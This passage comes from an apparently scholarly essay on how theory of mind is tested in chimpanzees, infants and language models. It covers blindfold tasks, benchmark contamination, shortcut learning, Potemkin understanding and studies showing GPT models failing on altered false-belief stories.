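Povinelli and Vonk thought an experiment could distinguish reading minds from reading behaviour if the subject had to use its own experience to work out what someone else can see. In an earlier study, chimpanzees that had played with buckets could beg for food from either of two people, one with a bucket over her head and one holding a bucket on her shoulder. They showed no preference for the person who could see them. Even a preference would not have shown that they understood seeing, because they might simply have learnt how people behave when something covers their eyes.

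Povinelli and Vonk, adapting an idea from the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, imagined a chimpanzee with two buckets to try on. The red one leaves her in total darkness, but she can see through the blue one. She then meets, for the first time, people wearing the buckets. If she begs from the person in the blue bucket, she must be using what it was like to wear the bucket herself, because she has had no chance to learn a rule about how people in blue buckets behave. The test works only if the colours are arbitrary and she has never watched anyone else wear the buckets.

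Senju, Southgate and colleagues (2011) ran an experiment of this kind with infants in *Do 18-month-olds really attribute mental states to others?* One group wore an opaque blindfold, and the other wore a trick blindfold that looked identical but was transparent from the inside. The infants could not see themselves or anyone else wearing one, and Senju and colleagues point out that this kept them from learning how people in blindfolds behave.

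The infants then watched a puppet hide an object in a box. An actor put on the same kind of blindfold the infants had worn, and the puppet took the object away. According to *A Brain-Inspired Model of Theory of Mind*, an earlier version of the task, by Southgate and colleagues, taught infants to expect a reach after two small doors lit up and a chime sounded. The actor then reached through the door next to the object. Because infants had learned this cue, the experimenters could record where they looked before the actor moved.

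Infants who had worn the opaque blindfold expected the actor to act as though the object was still in the box, but infants who had worn the trick blindfold did not. Both groups had seen much the same events, with the object gone and the actor in a blindfold that looked the same, so their expectations presumably differed because of what they had experienced while wearing their own blindfolds. Senju and colleagues called this "compelling evidence" that 18-month-olds work out what other people can see and understand how that affects what those people believe.

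An infant could perhaps also pass by using a rule about behaviour learnt from wearing the opaque blindfold herself, but the rule would have to be very close to "people who wear this don't know what happened". She couldn't reach for things or respond to what happened in front of her while she wore it, and she might have expected the same of anyone else. That expectation doesn't predict that the actor will later reach for the empty box. To predict that, she would need something more like "people who wear this carry on afterwards as if nothing had happened in the meantime".

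In 2019 Fumihiro Kano and colleagues reported a similar result with great apes, using a barrier in place of the blindfold. Apes that had learned the barrier was opaque expected an actor behind it to search where he had last seen an object, while apes that had learned it was see-through did not. If the finding is right, Call and Tomasello's 2008 conclusion that there was no evidence of chimpanzees understanding false beliefs is out of date.

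Results from other species are mixed. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer others' visual access* (2024) reports a negative result, but the raven study reports that ravens take account of rivals they can't see. The experimenters made the birds aware of a peephole in a closed window and played recordings of other birds from behind it. They tested whether a raven would hide its food differently if a rival might be watching through the hole. The ravens couldn't use a rule about which way a rival was facing, because no rival was in view. The raven researchers also argue that false-belief tasks are the wrong way to settle this question, since an animal might understand seeing without understanding belief.

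A study of adults makes the infant result harder to interpret. *Evidence against implicit belief processing in a blindfold task* (2023) found that another person's false belief did not affect adults' own responses when they had to work out that belief from their experience with a blindfold. Earlier studies did find such effects, but they may have been measuring shifts of attention rather than reasoning about beliefs. Alternatively, the blindfold task may require reasoning too demanding for adults to do spontaneously. They have to recognise the blindfold, remember what it was like to wear, apply that to the other person, and then work out what she believes. If adults find that too hard without prompting, it is surprising that 18-month-olds managed it, though the two studies measured different things.

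### Submentalizing

In her own criticism, published in 2014, Heyes proposed that general processes such as attention and memory can produce the same results as mindreading, without any need for behaviour rules. She called this "submentalizing". Behaviour rules are about what people do, whereas these processes may have nothing to do with people in particular.

The dot-perspective task is her best example. An adult sees a picture of a room with dots on its walls and an avatar, a computer-drawn person, standing in the middle. In some pictures the avatar faces all the dots, and in others some of them are behind it. People are quicker to report what they themselves see when the avatar would see the same dots. Some researchers took this to mean that we automatically work out what others see, even when doing so slows us down.

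But Gurney and colleagues describe experiments in which replacing the avatar with an arrow produces the same effect, while replacing it with a plain rectangle doesn't. Since arrows can't see, the likely explanation is that both the arrow and the avatar point to one side and draw the viewer's attention to the dots there. This removes the reason for thinking that people consider what the avatar sees, though it doesn't prove that they ignore it, because different processes can produce similar delays.

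Critics have raised similar doubts about infants. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon tested 15-month-olds with a method that assumes infants look longer at things they don't expect. According to *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks*, after someone had moved a toy while an actor was away, the infants looked longer when she searched in its new place than when she searched where she had left it. They seemed to expect her to act on her false belief, more than two years before children usually pass the Sally-Anne test.

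But infants also look longer at things that are merely unfamiliar, so the experimenter has to show that the two endings differ only in how well they fit the actor's belief. This is difficult because the actor reaches to a different place in each. Infants might also expect people to search where they last dealt with an object, without considering what those people believe.

A more basic problem is that the results may not be reliable. Gurney and colleagues note that findings from Onishi and Baillargeon's design have a poor record of replication. Studies of where infants look in anticipation, the measure that Senju and colleagues used, have also been hard to replicate. *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* (2018) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the effect in two-year-olds. These findings matter because many psychologists have used them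 to argue that people have two systems for following beliefs, a fast unconscious one from infancy and a deliberate one from about the age of four. A failed replication weakens the evidence that infants have the first system, though it doesn't show that they lack it.

### A good task and a bad one

Two criteria that Quesque and Rossetti published in 2020 cover most of these complaints. The subject shouldn't be able to pass the test using only its own knowledge, and the experimenter should be able to rule out lower-level processes.

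The blindfold task controls well for both the infant's own knowledge and differences in what attracts her attention. The infant knows that the object has gone, so if she relied on her own knowledge, she would have no reason to expect the actor to reach towards the box. The two blindfolds look the same, so anything attention-grabbing about the actor's appearance or movements would have affected both groups equally. The task lacks a good record of replication, but this is a weakness in the evidence rather than the design.

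The dot-perspective task fails both. The experimenter asks people what they themselves see, so they can answer every question correctly without considering the avatar. The delay in their answers is the only evidence that they considered it, and an arrow also causes a delay.

The food competition task meets the first criterion but fails the second. The subordinate has to act on a difference between where it saw the food go and what the dominant saw, but the experimenter can't rule out that the subordinate is following a rule about who was facing the food.

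### Carrying the tests over to artificial agents

Some AI researchers have tried to learn from this history. In *Social Cognition Paradigms ex Machinas*, Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues (2021) reviewed 21 tasks from research on people and animals and proposed rebuilding many of them for artificial agents. Their agents move from square to square on a simple simulated board called a gridworld.

An experiment on honeybees by the ecologist James Gould illustrates the difficulty of telling mind reading from behaviour reading. Bees that had found flowers on a boat in the middle of a lake returned to the hive and danced to show the location, but no other bees went. When Gould moved the boat near the far shore, others did go. The bees seemed to refuse to believe that there were flowers in the middle of a lake. They might also have been avoiding the smell of lake water, so the experimenters moved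 the whole hive to a field and put out flowers in matching positions. The bees still preferred the spot that corresponded to the shore. That rules out the smell, but the bees could have checked each location against their own memory of the area without considering what the dancers believed.

Michelson and colleagues work out the food competition task in most detail. Agents appear as red triangles and food as a green circle, and doors can be open, closed or transparent. The conditions include those used by Hare, Call and Tomasello, in which the dominant either watches the food being hidden, misses it, or is replaced by a different competitor. A harder version, based on Penn and Povinelli's criticism, has several lanes with a food bucket in each, and presents nine conditions in random order to prevent any single simple strategy from succeeding. A complicated strategy might still succeed, as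 one would expect from the logical problem.

Before the test, an agent has to learn that food can be under certain tiles, that competitors will take any food they see, and how the doors work. This training could easily spoil the experiment, because an agent that has watched thousands of competitors in front of open and closed doors may have learned how they behave in each case. The same concern applies to ToMnet, a network that DeepMind researchers built in 2018 to predict what agents in a gridworld will do and tested on versions of the Sally-Anne task.

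Experimenters can control an artificial agent's whole history, which they can't do with a chimpanzee or a child. Michelson and colleagues suggest training some agents with translucent glass and others without it. They also include a goggles task, taken from research with chimpanzees, in which the subject first learns from its own experience whether it can see through an object that looks opaque. The experimenter could make certain that an artificial agent had never watched anyone else use the object.

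Michelson and colleagues were still building their testbed when they published and had no results to report. They expected people to argue about any single task, as psychologists do, and didn't think the testbed would ever support a verdict as simple as "has ToM". They hoped to compare how an agent does across many versions, and to directly examine what it perceives and believes. Even the blindfold test would need redesigning for a language model, because the model has never worn a blindfold and its training text is full of descriptions of how blindfolded people behave.

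## How it differs from overfitting to a benchmark

People who doubt a language model's score on a theory-of-mind test often suspect that the model has seen the questions before. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with an agreed way of scoring them. Most theory-of-mind benchmarks are public, so their stories can end up in training data. The usual check is to test the model on new stories of the same kind. If it does much worse on them, its old score came partly from familiarity. If it does just as well, it could still be an imposter, because a cue that predicts the right answer in every old story will probably predict it in the new ones too.

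### Four ways a score can mislead

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies, in the training data. A model trained on the Sally-Anne story and its answer can repeat the answer. Something similar probably happened with GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, report that scores dropped significantly on a new set of similar questions, and they think contamination is the likely reason.

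A system overfits when it does better on the items used to train or tune it than on new items of the same kind. This can happen even if no test questions leak into the training data. Suppose a developer tries fifty prompts on the same hundred stories and keeps the one with the highest score. She has partly chosen a prompt that suits the quirks of those stories, so it will probably score a little lower on a hundred new ones. The difference between the two scores is the overfitting gap.

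A surface cue is a feature of a test item that correlates with the right answer but isn't the mental state being tested, such as the order in which a story mentions the containers. If the correlation holds for all stories of that kind, a system can also use the cue to answer questions about new stories correctly.

A test can also measure the wrong ability. A story in which six people move a dozen objects between four rooms may mostly test whether the reader can keep track of objects, even if the last question is about a belief. A system could answer that question correctly without using a shortcut and still show little about its theory of mind. It might also understand everyone's beliefs but fail because it lost track of an object.

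| Failure | Cause | A check that exposes it | A check that misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Test items or close copies got into the training data | Searching the training data for items with the same content | Searching only for the exact wording |
| Overfitting | Someone trained or tuned the system on the same items again and again | Fresh items of the same kind | Running the old items again |
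| Reliance on a surface cue | A feature goes with the right answer across the whole kind of item | Diagnostic items, on which the cue gives the wrong answer | Fresh items of the same kind |
| Wrong ability | The designers chose a task that needs something other than the ability in the test's name | Comparison with other tests, both of the same ability and of different ones | More items of the same kind, even with every cue removed |

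Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is named after. Nobody can check it directly for theory of mind, because there is no independent measure of that ability to compare with the score. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl described an indirect check in 1955, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies to language models. Scores on different tests of one ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). For example, scores on false-belief stories should correlate more strongly with scores on faux pas stories than with scores on memory tests. But scores can also correlate because the tests share a cue. If ten benchmarks all copy the Sally-Anne pattern, a system that has learnt a cue common to them can do well on all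 ten without inferring mental states.

Benchmark designers often don't examine construct validity. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence of it. That figure includes even authors who merely suggested that their design was closer to what users want. Most articles (78.2%) defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

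### A rule that passes every fresh story

Fresh test items don't expose a system's reliance on a surface cue. Suppose a system answers every question about where a character will look for an object by checking whether the character was out of the room when the object moved. If so, it answers with the old place; otherwise, it answers with the new one.

The system gets 100% on a published set of ordinary Sally-Anne stories. A sceptical researcher writes another set with new names, objects and rooms, and the system gets 100% on those too. There is no gap between the two scores, so by the usual standard the system has generalised perfectly. In a sense it has, because the rule is correct for every story in which leaving the room means missing the move.

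If the character leaves the room but watches the move through a window, or a friend phones to tell her about it, the rule still gives the old place. The system therefore scores 0% on these stories, which are diagnostic items for this rule. A researcher could also write stories in which the character stays in the room but falls asleep before the move, and the rule would wrongly give the new place.

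On a test with 80 ordinary items and 20 diagnostic stories about windows and phones, the system would score 80% by getting every ordinary item right and every diagnostic item wrong. A system that understands beliefs fairly well but makes occasional mistakes could get the same total, so a researcher who mixes the two kinds of item needs to report their scores separately.

Bayes' rule gives the evidential value of a pass. In its odds form, it is:

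odds after the test = odds before the test × P(pass | inference) / P(pass | rule)

Suppose a system that infers beliefs passes an ordinary item with probability 0.95, allowing for slips, and a system that follows the rule does too. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.95 = 1, so a pass doesn't change the odds that a system infers beliefs rather than follows the rule. A thousand passes on ordinary items wouldn't change them either, because each pass multiplies the odds by 1.

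Suppose that on a diagnostic item, inference still passes with probability 0.95 but the rule passes with probability only 0.05. A single pass now favours inference by 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1. That should make someone who initially thought the two equally likely 95% confident in inference, and leave someone who began at 19 to 1 against it undecided. A failure favours the rule by the same ratio.

These figures compare inference with only one rule. A longer rule with exceptions for windows and phone calls would pass the new items as often as inference does, and the ratio would return to 1. As with the logical problem about chimpanzees, an item can distinguish inference only from rules that fail it.

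A system can also overfit a little without being an imposter. If it really does work out characters' beliefs, it might still score 98% on stories it has practised and 90% on fresh ones, because practice helped it with their wording. The system with the rule about leaving the room is an imposter even though it hasn't overfitted at all.

### A rule that solves a real benchmark

In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found a rule of this kind in Hi-ToM, a benchmark that asks about beliefs several levels deep, such as where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are. A model they had trained on Hi-ToM scored over 95% on questions with three or four levels of belief, but 89.5% on the easier questions with one or two. Its written reasoning also made little sense.

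When they looked through the stories by hand, they found that the right answer was nearly always the object's location when the outermost character left the scene. In the question about the beans, that character is Nathan. The rule doesn't use what Emma and Jack saw, but it gives the right answer to 95% of Hi-ToM's questions, and to 99% of those with three or four levels.

Zhong and colleagues then checked eight theory-of-mind datasets in two ways. They showed a language model a small sample of each dataset and asked it to suggest shortcuts, such as "name the first character mentioned". They turned each suggestion into a mechanical rule and tested it on questions outside the sample. A rule counted as a plausible shortcut if it was at least 20 percentage points more accurate than guessing or always giving the most common answer. They also measured how well features of the wording, such as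 the length of an answer option, predicted which option was correct. They divided the mutual information between the feature and correctness by the entropy of correctness, which gave a score from 0 (the feature had no predictive value) to 1 (the feature fully determined which option was correct). They flagged any dataset that averaged 0.15 or more.

Four of the eight datasets failed the audit: Hi-ToM, ExploreToM, FANToM and ToMi. Shortcuts worked especially well on questions that need only a record of who was where, and less well on questions about intentions. The four datasets that passed may still have shortcuts, since the audit can find only rules that the language model generates and features that the researchers chose to measure.

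Zhong and colleagues trained two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 on ExploreToM and tested them on ExploreToM and Hi-ToM. They used three training methods, including one that rewarded the model for reasoning its way to a correct answer.

| | ExploreToM | Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, before training | 49.5% | 38.5% |
| Smaller model, after training | 93–96% | 31–33% |
| Larger model, before training | 62.0% | 43.6% |
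| Larger model, after training | 94–96% | 34–35% |

The models became very good at ExploreToM but worse than before at Hi-ToM, a different test of the same ability. Some of the drop may be due to the format, because Hi-ToM's questions have fifteen answer options and ExploreToM's don't. But training on one dataset doesn't have to lower scores on another. When Zhong and colleagues trained the larger model to reason about OpenToM, a dataset that had passed their audit, its score on ExploreToM rose from 62% to 71%.

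### Why training rewards shortcuts

A model can learn a rule about leaving the room only if the stories allow it, but something must also lead it to learn that rule instead of the one the designers intended. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. Their example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures that followed this pattern but no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learnt to go by position.

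At least three rules fit the training pictures. A network could tell the moons from the stars by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the pictures showed that the researchers cared about shape.

Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by the tests they pass. An overfitted rule works on the training pictures but fails on new ones sampled in the same way. A shortcut works on both and fails only on pictures that differ systematically from the training set. The intended rule works on all three kinds. Machine-learning researchers usually make a test set by shuffling their data and setting some aside, so the test pictures are sampled in the same way as the training pictures. Such a test set can be used to detect overfitting but not shortcuts.

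Once the network can get all the training pictures right by using position, training has hardly any errors left to reduce, so it does little to make the network sensitive to shape as well. Geirhos and colleagues add that gradient descent tends to find simple functions first. Collecting more data of the same sort often doesn't help. Cows usually stand on grass, so a network can learn to recognise grass instead of cows from a million photographs as easily as from a thousand.

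Which rule is simplest depends on the network and the data. A convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors across the whole picture, could not have learned the position shortcut. The rule about leaving the room would be enough for a model trained only on ordinary Sally-Anne stories. But novels often include characters who find out what happened in their absence, so a model trained on them would make errors if it used that rule. Training would then push it towards something better, either inference or a longer list of exceptions.

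In *Mind the Gap*, Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) apply the idea to theory of mind, mostly in agents that learn by trial and error to earn a reward. They argue that no task undoubtedly requires theory of mind, so nobody can train a system directly for it. Researchers have to pick a task they think requires it, and the agent is trained only to earn the reward. One group trained an agent on a simulated version of the chimpanzees' food competition. Aru and colleagues point out that the agent could have succeeded by combining the position of the food with the position and orientation of the dominant, without representing what the dominant saw.

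Aru and colleagues found possible shortcuts in several other tasks. In games where two players choose whether to cooperate, an agent can do well by copying the other player's last move, without predicting what that player intends. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints, an agent may be able to rely on statistical regularities in the play. They say explicitly that they have not shown that any agent used these shortcuts, so their list is only a reason for doubt.

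They also observe that children don't learn theory of mind by repeating the Sally-Anne task. A child comes to the test with an ability she acquired elsewhere, while an agent trained on the task may have learned only how to pass it. Language models fall somewhere in between. A model trained only on general text is more like the child, although that text may include the test, and one trained further on thousands of false-belief stories is more like the agent.

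Geirhos and colleagues adapt a rule that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed for animals in 1903: don't credit a machine with a high-level ability if shortcut learning is an adequate explanation. This advice is sensible when a machine gets a perfect score on ordinary items, because a one-line rule explains that score as well as inference does. It helps less when the only shortcut that fits the results is a long list of exceptions, because then it isn't obvious that the shortcut is the more modest explanation.

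### Tests that work only for people

Teachers usually trust that a pupil who passes an exam understands the subject and hasn't used some rule nobody has thought of. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* why this trust is reasonable for people but may not be for machines. People misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, and exam questions are designed to catch those. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get all their haikus wrong in the same way. A machine might misunderstand in ways that no person does, and an exam for people has no questions designed to catch those misunderstandings.

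They define this formally. Let X be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that marks each string in X as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f\* is the one correct interpretation. Let F_h be the set of interpretations people might have, and F_l the set language models might have.

- A keystone is a minimal set of strings S, contained in X, such that any f in F_h that agrees with f\* on all of S must be f\*.
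- A language model has Potemkin understanding if its f agrees with f\* on all of S, but f ≠ f\*.

A keystone is a set of questions that people can answer correctly only if they understand the concept being tested. It is also a valid test for language models if they misunderstand the concept in the same ways people do. If models can misunderstand it in other ways, a model may pass the keystone and still have the concept wrong. This is called Potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, which were fake façades put up to look like real settlements.

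The Sally-Anne task fits this scheme. Young children who fail it usually name the place where the marble really is, so one belief question and two control questions identify nearly all of them. Presumably, few children follow the rule about leaving the room without knowing that people can see through windows. The task may therefore be close to a keystone for a four-year-old, but it isn't one for a language model that could have learnt the rule from text.

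Mancoridis and colleagues distinguish Potemkin understanding from overfitting to a benchmark, a problem that fresh test items can solve. If a model gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions, it should get about 95% on another sample from the same source. But this doesn't show that the model can do anything else that a person with the same mark could do, unless one assumes that it has no Potemkin understanding.

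To test the assumption, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked them to use the concepts they had defined correctly, and counted the mistakes. GPT-4o, for example, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then recognised that its own words didn't rhyme.

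| Task | Potemkin rate |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether something is an example of the concept | 0.55 |
| Producing an example that meets certain conditions | 0.40 |
| Editing something to make it an example, or stop it being one | 0.40 |

The rate for the first task is scaled so that 1 means no better than guessing. Guessing would be wrong half the time, so a rate of 0.55 means about 28% of answers were wrong. The other two rates are simply the proportions of wrong answers.

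Reciting a definition may be too easy a test of understanding, since a student can recite the quadratic formula without knowing what to do with it. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore also required several correct classifications, but models that met this higher standard did only slightly better on further questions. They also asked models to judge their own examples. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is chance, the average inconsistency was 0.22, ranging from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o.

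In another test, models wrote and answered new questions related to exam questions they had got right, and then marked the answers. The researchers counted how often a mark differed from the expected mark. The Potemkin rate was 0.62, again with 1 as chance. They regard this as a lower bound, because the test doesn't detect when a model approves its own wrong answer.

These results show that a correct definition from these models was poor evidence that they could use the concept. The results are weaker evidence that the models fail in ways that people don't. Plenty of people can define a sonnet but can't write a good one. Mancoridis and colleagues claim that the tasks are easy for people, but they support this with examples of the models' mistakes, not with scores from people who took the same test. Their formal definition is also very strict, since one wrong answer anywhere in X makes f different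 from f\*. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and none of the 32 concepts was a test of what someone else believes.

### Checking a benchmark with a small model

A test designed for people may not work for machines, so its designers need to check that it does. Soubki and Rambow (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation*, use the term "machine validation" for any step that makes sure a machine's score doesn't come from patterns a machine might exploit but a person wouldn't. They surveyed 16 studies that tested theory of mind in language models. In almost all of them, researchers had checked the test items for problems a person could spot, but fewer than half included any machine validation.

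Five of the 16 studies found that a model did better than people on at least one measure, although Soubki and Rambow had to guess the human score for one of them. None of the studies that carried out machine validation were among these five.

This could be a coincidence, or the studies might differ in some other way, so Soubki and Rambow tested the benchmarks directly. They trained three small, old language models (BERT, GPT-2 and Flan-T5, each with about 110 to 250 million adjustable weights) on part of a benchmark and tested them on the rest. If such a simple system gets nearly everything right, the benchmark is either very easy or full of patterns that give the answers away.

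| Benchmark | Did a model beat people in the original study? | Average score of the small models |
|---|---|---|
| FANToM, yes/no questions | No | 65.8% |
| FANToM, multiple choice | No | 49.3% |
| Common-ToM | No | 61.3% |
| BigToM | Yes | 92.8–96.7% |
| SimpleToM | Probably | 96.6–100% |

For SimpleToM, Soubki and Rambow made sure no scenario appeared in both the training and test questions, so the small models were tested on new stories. They made no mistakes on two of the three kinds of question. A researcher checking only for overfitting would have found nothing wrong.

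The BigToM result is awkward because Hu and colleagues had held up the benchmark as an example of how to design a test around a particular computation, instead of just checking whether answers match those of humans. Evidently, a benchmark designed with that care can still be easy for a small model.

It is less clear what this shows about the large models that did well on these benchmarks. The small models could learn the patterns in BigToM because they had trained on it. A large model without such training could not pick up that dataset's quirks unless the dataset had contaminated its training text. It could still use a cue common to stories in general, such as a link between leaving a room and being wrong about what is in it. Soubki and Rambow leave open whether these benchmarks are simply easier or large models exploit patterns in them. Their training experiment also covers only two of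 the five studies in which models beat people. Two of the others used sets of 70 and 105 questions, which would be very little to train a small model on.

A benchmark that is hard for small models may still have shortcuts. FANToM did well in Soubki and Rambow's test, but a year later Zhong and colleagues flagged it as prone to shortcuts. The two findings are compatible because a cue can raise a score well above chance without bringing it near 100%. Soubki and Rambow also warn that their test is necessary but not sufficient.

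### Where the categories overlap

The four failures are easier to define separately than to tell apart in a real model. Fresh items usually expose both contamination and overfitting, but they can miss contamination if the training data contained items with the same content in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched all the data used in the later stages of training Olmo 3, an open language model, for such duplicates. They also deliberately trained models on duplicates. These models improved on items from the same benchmark that had no duplicate in the training data, but not on related benchmarks. Training on items that were only about similar things didn't have this effect. At realistic levels of contamination, reworded copies raised scores on the unseen items about as much as exact copies did,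 or more.

A model trained in this way would show little or no overfitting gap on fresh items from the benchmark. It may have learnt something that holds across the whole benchmark and nowhere else, in which case contamination has led it to a surface cue. Testing the model on a different benchmark for the same ability can detect this, which is how Zhong and colleagues found that their models' success on ExploreToM didn't carry over to Hi-ToM.

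A whole field can also overfit to a benchmark. Bean and colleagues describe how researchers keep the techniques that raise the score on a popular benchmark, so that over the years those techniques come to suit that benchmark in particular. They say this effectively contaminates the benchmark, even if no model has ever trained on its questions.

Reliance on a surface cue overlaps with low construct validity. If a system solves a benchmark by using such a cue, the benchmark doesn't measure theory of mind in that system, even if it measures it quite well in children who don't use the cue.

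Contamination can also make diagnostic items no more informative than ordinary ones. Once developers train on published stories about windows and phone calls, a model can learn the exceptions along with the rule.

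## The argument from altered test items

If a system works out what Sally believes from what she saw, a small change to the story shouldn't throw it off, as long as her belief is still easy to work out. The best-known argument that language models are imposters starts from this expectation:

1. A system that infers beliefs will keep answering correctly when someone alters a story in a way that leaves the inference easy.
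2. Language models that passed the original stories failed after alterations of this kind.
3. Therefore, they weren't inferring beliefs when they passed.

Critics made this argument in 2023 about models that developers have since replaced. It still matters because researchers have kept using the same alterations to test newer models.

### The scores that started the dispute

*Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) describes the two kinds of story Kosinski used, with 20 of each. The unexpected-transfer stories follow the Sally-Anne pattern. In the unexpected-contents stories, a container is mislabelled, and a character who has never seen the container before reads the label. According to *Understanding Large Language Models*, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote all 40 stories from scratch so that a model could not have memorised them.

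In the first version of the study (2023), the model completed one sentence about what was really in the container and two about what the character believed. The first sentence served the same purpose as the reality question in the Sally-Anne test. GPT-3.5 did so well that Kosinski compared it to nine-year-old children. But Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, point out that he had written only false-belief stories, so a model could pass by always assuming that the character was wrong. The 2024 version added matching stories in which the character's belief is true, and a model had to get every version of a story right to be credited with solving it. GPT-4's 75% comes from this stricter test.

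In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B tests of false belief, irony, hints, Strange Stories and faux pas. They ran each test 15 times on each model and compared the results with those of 250 people. The people and all three models scored almost perfectly on false belief. GPT-4 did better than people on irony, hints and Strange Stories, and worse only on faux pas.

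Critics objected that the published tests were probably in GPT-4's training data. But Strachan and colleagues had also written new items with the same logic, and GPT-4 did about as well on those. That makes memorisation an unlikely explanation, though GPT-4 could still have relied on a surface cue that the old and new items shared.

*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2026) reports a harder test. It has seven stories of about 200 words, each with ten statements about facts and ten about what the characters think of each other's thoughts. Models and people judged whether each statement was true. The statements about minds ranged from second to sixth order, with the ordinary Sally-Anne test counted as second-order. GPT-4 matched adults overall and beat them at the sixth order. Google's LaMDA scored 50% at every order, the score a model would get by giving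 the same answer to every statement.

The researchers collected 29,259 human answers, one from each person, and took the majority's verdict on each statement as the human answer. They therefore compared GPT-4 with a majority vote, which can be more accurate than a typical adult when most people are right and less accurate when most are wrong.

### Popcorn in a transparent bag

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) changed what the characters could know in two stories from the first version of Kosinski's study. In one of the original stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. GPT-3.5 correctly gave "chocolate" a 99% probability when completing a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag.

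In the altered story, the bag is transparent. Sam can see the popcorn, so she has no reason to believe the label, but GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%. Ullman made eight such changes, and GPT-3.5 gave the wrong answer the higher probability every time.

| Original story | Change | Probability of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sam finds popcorn labelled "chocolate" | The bag is transparent | 95% |
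| | Sam can't read | 98% |
| | A friend has told Sam that it's popcorn, and she believes him | 97% |
| | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out | The containers are transparent | 94% |
| | The cat is on the containers instead of in them | 97% |
| | Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | 97% |
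| | The question is about Mark, not John | 99% |

The last change is especially damaging because Mark moved the cat himself, so working out what he believes is no harder than working out what John believes. GPT-3.5 nevertheless answered that Mark thinks the cat is in the basket, as if anyone in a story like this must be wrong about where the object is.

Ullman expected people to object that a few failures shouldn't outweigh many successes. He compared the model to a machine that answers a hundred questions such as 5 × 5 correctly and then fails completely at 213 × 261. It would be silly to say that the machine has mastered over 99% of multiplication, because the failure suggests that it memorised the easy answers and never learnt a general method. This is a good reply when the failures follow a pattern, as the ones Ullman found do, but a single odd failure would be much weaker evidence.

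Ullman also used an indirect question, in which Sam is delighted to find the bag and the model has to say what she loves eating. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 correctly favoured "popcorn" by 58% to 36%. An earlier version of the paper had reported that the model answered incorrectly, and Ullman traced the difference to an extra space before one of the sentences. A model that changes its answer because of a stray space isn't reliably following what Sam can see. But a researcher who tests one story at a time also can't be sure that the change in meaning caused the failure.

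### Altering the rest of the stories

Kosinski replied, in a passage quoted in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), that Ullman had picked only two of his forty tasks. Shapira and colleagues dealt with this by applying Ullman's changes across the whole set, writing up to four altered versions of each story. GPT-4 gave these results on the transfer stories:

| Version of the story | GPT-4's accuracy |
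|---|---|
| Original | 97.5% |
| Someone tells the character about the move | 83.3% |
| The question is about the person who moved the object | 68.8% |
| The containers are transparent | 0% |
| The object is on the containers instead of in them | 0% |

A model that guessed between the two places would get about half of the altered stories right. GPT-4 scored 0%, which suggests that it was still giving the answer to the original story rather than just being confused by the new details. The rule about leaving the room would produce the same scores as GPT-4's on both the original stories and these two alterations.

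An older model, text-davinci-002, scored 66.7% on transparent containers and 71.4% on objects placed on top, the two alterations that GPT-4 failed completely. These higher scores don't necessarily reflect better understanding, because a model that tends to name the object's real location will get these altered stories right without inferring anyone's beliefs, and will do badly on the originals.

Shapira and colleagues also compared Kosinski's transfer stories with similar stories from the ToMi dataset, which leave out some details and repeat others. They reworded ToMi's questions to match Kosinski's format and excluded the second-order questions. GPT-4 scored 87% on Kosinski's stories and 52% on ToMi's. This is useful evidence because the ToMi stories don't require understanding that a character can see through a transparent object.

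They concluded that the models relied on shallow heuristics, and suggested possible sources for two of them. People seldom write about things that go as expected, so a model trained on their writing may favor the surprising ending, in which the character is wrong. Developers also train models to be helpful, which may lead the models to treat every detail as important, including a label that Sam can't read. If either suggestion is right, the model is using the mention of a misleading label as a surface cue, since stories that mention one usually have someone who is misled.

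Shapira and colleagues go too far when they say that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task doesn't have a general theory of mind. Nobody would apply that standard to people, who often misjudge each other. A failure counts against a model only if the altered story was easy, and easy for the right reasons.

### Which step did GPT-4 miss?

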